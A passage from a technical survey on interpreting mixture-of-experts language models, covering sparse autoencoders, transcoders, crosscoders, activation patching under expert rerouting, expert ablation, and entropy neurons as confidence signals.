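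The fairest comparison is between the dense Qwen3-1.7B and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have the same residual stream width and both have SAEs with 32K features and k = 50. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form a second such pair. Since the SAE weights are public, anyone could measure variance explained on the same text in both members of a pair, but the MoE models are also deeper and more capable, which could affect the result. The Qwen Team built the SAEs mainly for practical uses. In one demonstration, they suppressed a Chinese-language feature to stop a Qwen3 model from mixing Chinese into an English answer. This shows that a feature can be useful, but not that features are equally useful in dense and MoE models.

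### A transcoder has to reproduce the switching

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE, but it reads the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b), ŷ = W_dec z

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2025) contrasts transcoders with SAEs of a layer's output. An SAE computes its features z from the layer's output y, which it must then reconstruct, while a transcoder computes z from the layer's input x. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer's computation, but only if it imitates the whole map from input to output.

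In an MoE layer, this map jumps whenever the selected experts change. A transcoder can also produce jumps, since its output jumps when one feature displaces another in the top k. The condition for activating a neuron in a routed expert is harder to match. A transcoder feature scores a token with a single weighted sum of x, whereas the neuron contributes only if its own pattern is present and its expert's router logit is among the highest in the layer.

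Suppose a neuron in one expert responds to closing brackets, and a token strongly matches this pattern but is routed to other experts. A transcoder feature with the neuron's input weights would activate and add an update that the real layer never makes. Training could add the expert's router weights to the feature's weighted sum, making false activations less common. But routing depends on how the expert's logit compares with more than a hundred others, and a single weighted sum can only approximate that comparison.

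Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained transcoders on layer 26 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and counted how many of the layer's neurons the transcoders recovered. They considered a neuron recovered if a single transcoder feature matched both its input and output directions with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The transcoders recovered 25.6% of the neurons, or 44.0% when training started from the neurons' own input directions. In layer 22 of the dense Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder with 256K features recovered 93%.

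This gap could come from the transcoders' sizes relative to their layers rather than from the switching. The Gemma layer has 10,240 neurons, and its transcoder had about 26 features per neuron. The Qwen layer has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for a model of that size has 262,144 features, or about two per neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski reduced the Gemma transcoder to 32K features, about three per neuron, it still recovered 78%. That suggests relative size isn't the whole explanation, though the models and the values of k also differed.

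The transcoder probably also misses some expert neurons because they are rarely active. Each of the Qwen layer's 256 routed experts runs on about 3% of tokens on average, so the transcoder gets few examples of what that expert's neurons do. Neurons that were active more often were more likely to have a matching feature, with an AUROC of 0.79. A transcoder could therefore miss many expert neurons even if it could fit the jumps.

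Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least a fourfold expansion, which would mean more than 526,000 features for this layer. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use transcoders on MoE models in practice, and they see less need for them in those models. In a test on two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase was most active on that phrase in 75.6% of cases. The same was true of neurons in 20.1% of cases in the MoE model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and almost never in the dense model. They suggest that MoE models can represent such fine details in single neurons because they have many more neurons.

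### Training one dictionary for each expert

Another approach is to leave the switching to the router. A single expert is a small dense network, so its output changes smoothly with its input. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 routed experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. Their method uses an expert's dictionary only when the router selects that expert, and takes at most four features from it. With eight experts per token, the method considers 4,096 of its 65,536 features and uses at most 32.

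They trained both an SAE version, which rebuilds each expert's output, and a transcoder version, which predicts it from the layer's input. For comparison, they trained one dictionary for each routing rank, so the output of the router's first choice always went to the first dictionary, whichever expert that was. A final control kept 128 dictionaries but randomly reassigned experts to them for each text sequence. The scores are variance explained in the experts' outputs, weighted by their gate weights.

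| Dictionaries | Features stored | Features considered per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| One per routing rank, large | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| One per routing rank, small | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Random assignment of experts | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

Knowing which expert ran clearly helped, but part of the advantage is built in. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, and knowing which expert ran helps locate that subspace. The transcoder with random assignment was also bound to do badly, because a dictionary was given no information about which of the eight selected experts it had to predict. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge both points.

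Even the best transcoder version left more than half of the variance unexplained after training on ten million tokens, of which an average expert received about 625,000. Longer training may reduce this error. Bistras and Johnson didn't test whether the features make sense to a person, or how well the model would predict text if the dictionaries replaced the layer.

Features from such a dictionary also need careful interpretation, because the dictionary receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If the router spreads tokens evenly, a feature active on half of an expert's tokens is active on only about 3% of all tokens. It often has no value on the rest, because they went to other experts. Several experts may also have separate features for the same concept. Bistras and Johnson haven't measured this duplication, so the 65,536 features may represent far fewer concepts.

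### Attribution graphs hide the choice of route

The main reason to build transcoders is to trace a prediction back through the model. An attribution graph has a node for each input token, active feature and candidate output, and a link for each direct effect of one node on another. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the size of a link as

A(s → t) = a_s w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the effect on the target per unit of activation. A source with activation 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to its target. For these effects to add up, the method freezes attention patterns and normalisation at their values on the prompt, so the model behaves linearly around that prompt. Transcoders replace the feed-forward layers, the main nonlinear part that remains, with sums of features. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes, one can then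 follow the effects along linear paths.

In an MoE model, one would also have to freeze the choice of experts. The graph would then explain the prediction for a given route but not why the model took that route, so it would omit any effect a feature has on which experts the router selects. It would therefore understate the importance of the attention head in Qwen1.5-MoE that acted largely through routing. Graphs of dense models have a similar omission, since freezing the attention patterns leaves out why a token attends to one word and not another, but routing adds another frozen choice in every MoE layer.

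As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an attribution graph built from transcoders of MoE layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs directly from neurons, so they did not need a transcoder to imitate the layer. They traced 23 short prompts through Gemma 4 26B-A4B and added up the influence of each expert's neurons. They measured how concentrated this influence was with the Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one has nearly all of it. The index averaged 0.92 within a layer. It would have been 0.62 if the eight experts active on each token had shared that token's influence equally. The top two routed experts held more than half of the routed influence.

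In most layers, however, the routed experts together had at most about half of the total influence, and the shared expert had the rest. In layers 25 to 29, no routed neuron was influential enough to remain in the graphs. This resembles the finding on facts in Qwen1.5-MoE, where most of the important neurons were in shared experts. But Shabalin and Piotrowski warn that it may reflect a problem with how attribution graphs measure influence.

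### When a crosscoder calls a feature shared

A crosscoder computes one set of feature activations from two models that process the same text, then rebuilds each model's vector with a separate set of directions:

x̂_dense = W_dense z, x̂_MoE = W_MoE z

Feature i therefore has one activation, z_i, but two directions, d_i in the dense model and m_i in the MoE model. Chaudhari and colleagues, in their study of two five-layer models, applied this to the outputs of the third layer. Their training text consisted of equal parts of scientific papers, code and simple English stories. They classified each feature by the lengths of its directions:

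Δ_i = ½ [ (‖d_i‖ − ‖m_i‖) / max(‖d_i‖, ‖m_i‖) + 1 ]

A value of 0 means only the MoE model uses the feature, 1 means only the dense model does, and 0.5 means the feature's directions in the two models are equally long. The paper counts features below 0.3 as MoE-only, those above 0.7 as dense-only, and those in between as shared.

This formula ignores where the directions point, so a feature can count as shared even if its two directions are unrelated. Training also favours this outcome, because one feature that helps rebuild both vectors reduces two errors with a single activation. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) describe the same bias towards shared features in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. In their synthetic tests, crosscoders consistently learned shared features before those found in only one model.

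Chaudhari and colleagues took the near-zero similarity between directions to mean that the crosscoder overestimated what the models had in common. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the similarity, because models trained separately have no common coordinate system. One model might represent "inside a formula" along (1, 0) and the other along (0, 1), which gives a cosine similarity of 0 for the same concept. Comparing directions this way makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, because their coordinates start out identical. For separate models, one could first fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for the dense models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

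Chaudhari and colleagues instead designated some features as shared and forced each of them to use the same direction in both models. The training objective penalises active features, with weight λ_s for shared features and λ_f for the others. Earlier work comparing models with their fine-tuned copies set λ_s/λ_f between 0.1 and 0.2, so that the lower penalty would lead shared features to capture what the models had in common. With the separately trained models, this setting led to too many active features and poor reconstruction, and a ratio of about 0.7 worked better. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that stronger regularisation was necessary because the two models differed more than a model and its fine-tuned copy do.

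The lack of common coordinates suggests a more specific reason. If a concept has different directions in the two models, a reserved feature can fit at most one of them well. When the penalty for activating reserved features is very low, the crosscoder can activate many that fit poorly. Raising the ratio restores most of the penalty. If this is right, the new ratio reduces a problem caused by forcing the directions to match, which has little to do with experts.

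### Fewer features that fire more often

The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance and learned 910 MoE-only, 3,226 dense-only and 18,940 shared features. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that MoE models develop more specialised representations, while dense models spread information over broader features.

A feature labelled "dense-only" may still contribute to both models, because at a Δ of 0.7 its direction in the MoE model is 60% as long as its direction in the dense model. The counts also depend on the choice of cut-offs, since the values of Δ didn't form the three separate groups usually seen when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The lengths depend on the scale of each model's activations as well. If the dense model's activations were 1.7 times larger, a feature that mattered equally to both models would count as dense-only, and Chaudhari and colleagues don't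 describe any rescaling to prevent this. Training a crosscoder on two dense models that differ only in their random seed would show how many exclusive features appear without any difference in architecture.

Their measurements of how often features fire also conflict with the conclusion. MoE-only features were active on more tokens than shared features, and dense-only features were active on fewer. Specialised features normally fire rarely because they respond to a narrow kind of text, so by this measure the dense-only features would be more specialised. An MoE-only feature could still be specialised if it responds to one narrow kind of text that is common in the dataset, such as LaTeX in a dataset that is one-third scientific papers.

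Some MoE-only features might also track which expert the router chose. A feature that fires on every token a particular expert receives would have no counterpart in the dense model. Comparing the features' activations with the router's choices would test this. Reading the text on which the features fire would help to decide between these explanations, but Chaudhari and colleagues leave that to future work. Their study therefore shows that one can train a crosscoder on a dense and an MoE model, but not that the MoE model's features are more specialised.

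Another problem with comparing larger models is that differences in training can outweigh differences in architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model, with the dense DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, reserving features for each model that could not contribute to the other. They found a feature in gpt-oss-20b that controls whether it refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. This feature almost certainly comes from how OpenAI trained the model, not from its experts.

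Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, avoided both problems by comparing MoE models with copies they had fine-tuned to follow user preferences. They used a stricter cut-off of 0.9 and found 111 features specific to the fine-tuned copy of OLMoE, 157 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 132 for Mixtral, in each case less than 0.25% of the dictionary. They then linked each feature to the experts the router selected more often when the feature was active.

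Islam and colleagues also had a language model describe each feature, then tested how well the description predicted which examples activated it. The average F1 was 0.65 for OLMoE, 0.63 for Qwen3 and 0.70 for Mixtral. These descriptions were barely informative on average, since half the examples were active and answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. For the strongest activations, F1 rose to between 0.81 and 0.88.

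## Patching and ablation when an intervention can change the route

Probes and learned dictionaries describe a model's activations but don't show how those activations affect the output. To test that, researchers change an activation and measure how the output changes. The same code works on an MoE model, but the changed activation may lead the router to select different experts. The measured effect then comes from both the changed activation and the switch in experts, and the second cause doesn't exist in a dense model.

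### Patching and ablation in a dense model

Activation patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", record the output of one attention head, and insert it at the same place in a run on "The capital of Canada is". If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, the head carries information about the country. Ablation replaces the activation with zero or with an average over many prompts, so it doesn't need a second prompt.

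Patching can go in two directions, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls noising and denoising. Noising starts from the original ("clean") prompt and inserts an activation from an altered ("corrupted") one. Denoising starts from the corrupted prompt and restores the clean activation. The two can give very different results for the same component.

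A patch changes the input x of a later feed-forward layer by δ. In a dense model, the layer's output y changes by y(x + δ) − y(x), and the same neurons produce both terms.

### The two parts of an MoE layer's response

In an MoE layer, δ changes the router's input as well. Let g_i be the gate weights at x and g′_i the gate weights at x + δ, with zero for every unselected expert. The layer's response is

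Σ g′_i E_i(x + δ) − Σ g_i E_i(x)

Now add and subtract Σ g_i E_i(x + δ), which is what the original experts would output for the changed input at their original weights. The response splits exactly into two sums:

Σ g_i [E_i(x + δ) − E_i(x)] + Σ (g′_i − g_i) E_i(x + δ)

The first sum holds the route fixed and is the kind of response a dense layer would have. The second comes from rerouting, which includes experts entering or leaving the selection and changes in weight among the experts that stay.

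In the earlier four-expert example with Mixtral's gate rule, suppose a patch raises expert 3's router logit from 0.9 to 1.1, above expert 2's 1.0. The layer's output then includes 0.29 E_3 instead of 0.27 E_2, and expert 1's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.71.

Suppose that at full weight the first three experts would change the right word's score by 1, 2 and −1 on the original input, and by 1.1, 2.2 and −0.5 on the patched input. The layer originally adds 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 = 1.27 to the score. With the route fixed, the patch raises this to 1.40 because both of the original experts contribute more. With rerouting, it falls to 0.64. The fixed-route part of the patch's effect is therefore +0.13 and the rerouting part is −0.76, for a net change of −0.63.

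One could also change the gate weights first, while keeping the old input, and then change the experts' input. *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) splits the response in this order. In the example, the rerouting part is then −0.85 instead of −0.76. Neither order is more correct, so a study that reports "the effect of rerouting" has to state which order it used.

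### Why gradients miss the swap

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is

effect ≈ δ · ∇m(x)

where m is the quantity of interest, such as the right word's score, and ∇m(x) is its gradient on the original run. The gradient describes how m responds to arbitrarily small changes. In the example, a small enough change in the third logit leaves expert 3 unselected and has no effect under Mixtral's rule, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. If we change only this logit and keep the experts' input at x, the estimate is 0, but the score actually drops from 1.27 to 0.42.

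A common refinement averages the gradient over several points between the two states. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) uses ten points in its study of dense models. This helps when the response is curved, but no number of points can account for a jump. As the third logit rises from 0.9 to 1.0, the score stays the same. At 1.0 it drops by 0.81, because 0.27 E_3 replaces 0.27 E_2. From 1.0 to 1.1 it drops by a further 0.04 as expert 3 gains weight. The gradients on either side of the jump account only for the 0.04 drop.

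*RouterInterp* takes the gradient of the margin by which the router selects or rejects an expert, instead of the gradient of the output. This gradient can still predict a swap, because the margin changes smoothly until the competing expert changes. Expert 3 starts with a margin of −0.1, so a predicted change of +0.2 indicates that the router will select it. Measuring the swap's effect on the output then requires running the model.

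### Three experiments with three answers

The same patch in the example lowers the correct word's score by a lot, lowers it by less, or raises it, depending on how a researcher treats the route.

| Treatment of the route | Layer output | Score | Change from 1.27 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it respond | Σ g′_i E_i(x + δ) | 0.64 | −0.63 | What does the patch do when the model runs normally? |
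| Freeze it | Σ g_i E_i(x + δ) | 1.40 | +0.13 | What does the changed input do inside the original experts? |
| Patch only the router | Σ g′_i E_i(x) | 0.42 | −0.85 | What does the changed choice of experts do by itself? |

Letting the route change in response to an intervention is the natural way to predict the intervention's effect in use. Freezing the route is closer to what patching measures in a dense model, but it makes experts process inputs that the router would have sent elsewhere, so they may behave unusually. Patching only the router has a similar problem, because a newly selected expert receives an input that the router would not normally have sent to it.

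In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) ran all these combinations on OLMoE. Models store intermediate results of attention to avoid recomputing them, and Gu disturbed the computation with the rounding error from simulated 4-bit storage. Disturbing the computation but imposing the clean route and its gate weights raised the loss by 0.058 nats per token (a nat is the unit of log-probability in natural logarithms). Imposing the disturbed route on a clean computation raised it by 0.009, and changing both together raised it by 0.076. Rerouting therefore raised the loss about twice as much in a disturbed model (0.0175) as in a clean one (0.0092).

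The route accounted for about 31% of the damage on average over five repetitions. This was a single researcher's pilot study on 96 text sequences, and the changes came from rounding error rather than a targeted patch. It is still direct evidence from an MoE model that the effect of a route depends on what else has changed.

Gu's results also show that an average can hide large effects that offset each other. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful route changes added 0.204 nats and beneficial ones removed 0.182, for a net increase of about 0.022. A patch could likewise reroute many tokens, with large consequences for each, and still appear to have almost no effect through routing on average.

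The layer in which a researcher freezes the route also matters. In OLMoE, more than half of the net damage from rerouting fell on tokens whose experts had changed in an earlier layer but not in the layer where Gu measured the result. Freezing the route in only one layer still allows rerouting in every later layer.

This choice also arises in dense models, in a milder form, because a patch can change which earlier tokens the attention heads attend to. When Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores while steering three dense models, steering performance dropped by only 8.83%. That result may not carry over to freezing expert routing, because attention scores change smoothly while experts switch abruptly.

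### Forcing the route without editing the activations

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, intervened only on the router of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded which expert scored highest in each layer on one kind of token, such as the colon in a clock time. They then added 8 to those experts' logits while the model processed the colon before a data type in Python code. The share of digits in the generated text rose from 9% to 79%. When they instead forced one random expert per layer, the share was 2%.

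Forcing the route for a topic had a subtler effect. A route built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random route did, but their probability only rose from 0.0012 to 0.0083, and the generated text barely changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits persist because each one makes the next more likely. Forcing the route on the first token alone raised the share of digits to 21%.

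These results don't fully isolate the effect of expert choice. The intervention covered many layers, and the experts received their original input only in the first. The choice of expert determined which words became more likely, but the size of the increase depended on the expert's gate weight, which the intervention also changed. The router's first choice normally has a weight of about 0.42, but the added 8 raised the forced expert's weight to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight of the religion experts to 0.42 before rescaling, the probability of religious words was still 3.5 times its normal value. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect vanished.

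Other studies have used router-only interventions for practical purposes. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) raises the logits of experts associated with English or Chinese, in the middle layers only, while the model processes other languages. *RouteVerify* (2026) uses routing interventions to check individual reasoning steps.

### Routing as an interaction between components

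Researchers usually treat the result of a patch as the contribution of the patched component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that noising measures something broader:

noising effect = pure effect + interaction

Denoising measures the pure effect, which is the change when only this component has its clean value. The interaction is the extra change that depends on the rest of the model also being in its clean state. It arises because the residual stream carries information around every component, and later layers combine that information nonlinearly with the component's output.

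An experiment on GPT-2, a dense model, demonstrated this with a task that requires completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. One attention head had a pure effect of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, so noising measured an effect of only 0.29. Ranking by noising alone placed the head 12th, although it had the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. Removing all the heads also did less damage than removing only the 26 that make up the known mechanism, because the remaining heads pushed towards the wrong name once the mechanism was gone.

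The study did not test an MoE model, so its implications for routing are inferred. Suppose that in the four-expert example, one component adds 0.06 to the third logit and the rest of the model adds another 0.06. Either one alone leaves the logit at 0.96, below the 1.0 needed to displace expert 2. Together they bring it to 1.02, and the right word's score drops by about 0.81. The component's measured effect is 0 under denoising and the entire −0.81 under noising, because the whole effect comes from the interaction between the component and the rest of the model.

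Routing should also produce interactions where a dense model would have hardly any. For smooth networks, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the size of the component's change, times the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, times the curvature of the later layers. Interactions are therefore small when the two prompts are very similar. Top-k selection is not smooth, so this guarantee fails in an MoE model whenever the route changes. Choosing similar prompts makes expert swaps less frequent but doesn't reduce the effect of each swap. If expert 3 had started only 0.001 below expert 2, two changes of 0.0006 would have caused nearly the same drop of 0.81.

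### How much real interventions change the route

How much this matters in practice depends on how often patches and steering vectors cause rerouting, and on how much the rerouting contributes to their effects. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) added steering vectors to Mixtral and compared the router logits with those from an unsteered run. The cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of logits point in the same direction, grew from 0.04 in layer 17 to 0.12 in layer 27. These distances don't show how often the selected experts changed.

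Natural changes in the style of a response seem to disturb routing much less than steering does. When Zhang and colleagues put a fixed instruction to refuse in front of coding and translation requests, the router's probabilities on the original words of the request diverged by less than 0.04, compared with 0.41 between coding and translation. This suggests that much of the rerouting under steering is a side effect of the vector, since the model can change how it answers while using nearly the same experts.

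Language may behave in a similar way, at least at first. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split the hidden state into a part that affects the router logits and a part that cannot, because the router's weight matrix maps it to zero. In the middle layers of six MoE models, information about the language of the text was mostly in the second part. A patch that changes only the language there should therefore hardly alter the choice of experts in that layer. Athmaram and colleagues also failed to steer language by forcing the route, which fits this result.

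An intervention that leaves the current layer's route unchanged may still change the next layer's. Ye and colleagues found that the part of the hidden state with no effect on the current route predicted the next layer's top expert with 65% to 75% accuracy, compared with about 35% for the part that determines the current route. Each layer's experts and attention heads turn some of the information that doesn't affect one router into information that affects the next.

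Zhang and colleagues used the same split to build a steering method. They remove the part of each steering vector that would change the router logits, then repeat the correction in later layers. They argue that rerouting is a main reason steering methods designed for dense models do poorly on MoE models, and four such methods worked considerably better on Mixtral when they imposed the clean route. But Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, successfully steered three MoE models, including Mixtral, while letting the route change. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues changed 20 of Mixtral's layers, which gives the route more chances to shift than changing one well-chosen layer.

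The correction also differs from freezing the route, because it removes part of the change from the experts' input too. On a test of truthful answers, the method raised average accuracy across six models from 41.0% to 58.6%. Measuring how much of this gain comes from stable routing would require a run that uses the same vectors but leaves the route free.

Caruzzo and colleagues give the best estimate of how much naturally occurring rerouting contributes. They tested seven MoE models on the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. The rerouting part of each layer's response was 9% to 14% as large as the layer's output and 2% to 6% as large as the residual stream. Across the seven models, the part due to changed input was 1.6 to 4.1 times larger than the rerouting part.

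They then added the recorded rerouting part to the run without the example, in every MoE layer of three models. This changed 3% to 4% of the models' top predictions, less than half as many as the worked example did. Random noise of the same size changed 58% to 74% as many predictions as the rerouting part did. Most of the effect therefore came from disturbing the layer at all, rather than from which experts the router had chosen. However, adding an example to a prompt is a mild, natural change, and a strong steering vector could take the model much further from its usual routes.

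### What it means to remove an expert

Ablating a neuron in a dense model leaves a gap that nothing else fills within the layer. In an MoE layer, "removing expert 2" could mean at least three different operations. In the four-expert example, with the original input, they give three different results:

| What replaces expert 2 | Layer output | Score | Change from 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the other gate weight stays as it was | 0.73 E_1 | 0.73 | −0.54 |
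| Nothing, but the remaining gate weight rises to 1 | 1.00 E_1 | 1.00 | −0.27 |
| The next expert in the ranking | 0.75 E_1 + 0.25 E_3 | 0.50 | −0.77 |

The first operation measures what the expert's output contributed. The second also scales up the outputs of the remaining experts, which can hide a loss or create a new one. The third shows how the model would run without the expert, which matters to someone who wants to delete it. A small effect from the third operation might mean that expert 3 is a good substitute, and a large one might mean that expert 3 does harm. The same ambiguity affects the removal of experts that hold factual knowledge.

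OLMoE's gate rule also requires choosing whether to exclude an expert before or after the softmax. Excluding expert 2 before the softmax gives experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.72 and 0.24, while excluding it afterwards gives them 0.57 and 0.19. Athmaram and colleagues had a related problem when they forced experts in OLMoE, because the bias they added raised the total gate weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. Forcing the clock-time route then had no effect on the share of digits. Once they rescaled the weights to the normal total, the share rose from 4% to 28%. Gu forced the opposite gate rule on the same model and found that rerouting did 7 to 10 times as much damage when the weights weren't rescaled.

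*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* uses the first operation, setting the top-ranked expert's weights to zero in one layer at a time, so the expert keeps its place but outputs nothing. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Athmaram and colleagues removed single experts from the religion route where the router had selected them naturally, and found no reliable drop compared with removing other experts. They don't state whether another expert took the removed expert's place, so the model may have compensated within the layer or in later ones.

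Removing a component can also change the routing in later layers. Caruzzo and colleagues gradually reduced the output of the shared experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite without changing the router. As the output fell, the routes with and without the worked example became more different, and the rerouting part of the response grew by up to 57%. Ablating a shared expert therefore measures both the loss of its output and the change in which routed experts run afterwards.

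Removing a random expert as a control takes more care than removing a random neuron. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per token, so a randomly chosen expert is inactive about 94% of the time, and removing it then does nothing. Almost any active expert would look important by comparison. The control has to be an expert that the router selected for the same token in the same layer, with a similar gate weight and output length. If the experiment lets the router select a replacement expert, the replacement should be the same for both removals.

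Matching control experts on their average behaviour isn't enough. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) found in *From Observation to Intervention* that statistics such as how often the router uses an expert don't predict the damage from removing it. The gate weight on the individual token did predict it in OLMoE's last MoE layer, though the effect was small. The choice of control can also change the size of a result. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the religion route, religious words became 3.7 times as likely as when they forced experts with a similar frequency of use, and 6.6 times as likely as when they forced experts with a similar output length. On a second list of religious words, the figures were 7.4 and 1.5. They matched one property at a time, so neither comparison rules out the other property as a cause.

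Patches to the residual stream also need a matched control, usually a random vector of the same length. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router logits depend on at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions, so on average a random vector has about 6% of its squared length in directions that affect the route. A steering vector may have much more. The random vector would then cause less rerouting, and a researcher could mistake the effect of rerouting for the effect of the concept. A better control would match the steering vector's length separately in the directions that affect the router logits and in those that don't.

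## Confidence signals found in dense models, and which depend on fixed neurons

Whether a confidence signal carries over from a dense model to an MoE model depends largely on which part of the network carries it. In dense models, researchers have found such signals in single neurons of the last layer, in learned features of the residual stream, and in information that attention moves from an answer to the text after it. Routing is most likely to disrupt the single-neuron signals, because a neuron in a routed expert doesn't run on every token.

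### Four things called confidence

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" to a question about the capital of Australia. Its confidence in that answer could mean four things:

- the spread of its next-token distribution, meaning how much probability "Sydney" had and how much went to other words
- an internal estimate of being correct, meaning a pattern in the activations that differs between right and wrong answers, whether or not it affects the output
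- the confidence that the model states in words, such as "80%" or "probably"
- calibration, meaning how closely any of these, expressed as a probability, matches the actual rate of being right

Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a single answer can't be well or badly calibrated.

The usual measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p log p. With four answer options, entropy is 0.17 nats if one option has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, and 1.39 nats if all four are equally likely. High entropy doesn't always mean uncertainty about the facts, because a model may split its probability between two ways of starting the same right answer. A model can also give a wrong answer with low entropy.

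Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 22 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

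AUROC instead measures the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. If a model gives 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is about 0.39 if only 60% of its answers are right. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models and found almost no correlation between the two measures when they judged confidence by hedging words.

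### Neurons that flatten the whole distribution

A single neuron can make a dense model less confident while leaving its ranking of words almost unchanged. Before the unembedding, the model normalises the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its own size. If a neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero, it doesn't directly change any word's score. But it makes the residual stream larger, so the normalisation divides everything else by a larger number. All the scores shrink together, which flattens the distribution.

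Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that "entropy neurons" work this way. They looked for last-layer neurons with large output weights but little effect on the relative scores of words. Training usually penalises large weights, so weights that stay large probably do something useful. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding converts 768 dimensions to 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions have almost no effect on any of those scores. The entropy neurons' output lay almost entirely in those directions.

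To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They then did the same while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the scores. The share of the effect that passes through normalisation is

1 − direct effect / total effect

On 25,600 tokens of web text, the total and direct effects were about the same for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger than the direct effect, in some cases many times larger. Six other dense models, the largest of which was LLaMA2 7B, had similar neurons.

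When a passage occurs twice, a model can usually predict the second copy with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, and capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average on the first copy. This reduced entropy on the second copy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong. The neuron's activation on the second copy depended on induction heads, which are attention heads that detect repetition. Disabling three of them brought the activation close to its level on the first copy.

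The study also describes token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When a model is uncertain about the next word, it can fall back on how common each word is in general. In Pythia 410M, predictions with higher entropy were closer to the overall word frequencies. One token-frequency neuron made the model less confident by suppressing common words. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model on average predicts common words more often than their frequency warrants, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the true frequencies.

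Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often makes models overconfident. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Largely the same neurons qualified as entropy neurons before and after post-training, and Du and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. However, comparing which neurons qualify wouldn't detect a change in how active they are.

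### Features for being unsure and features for being wrong

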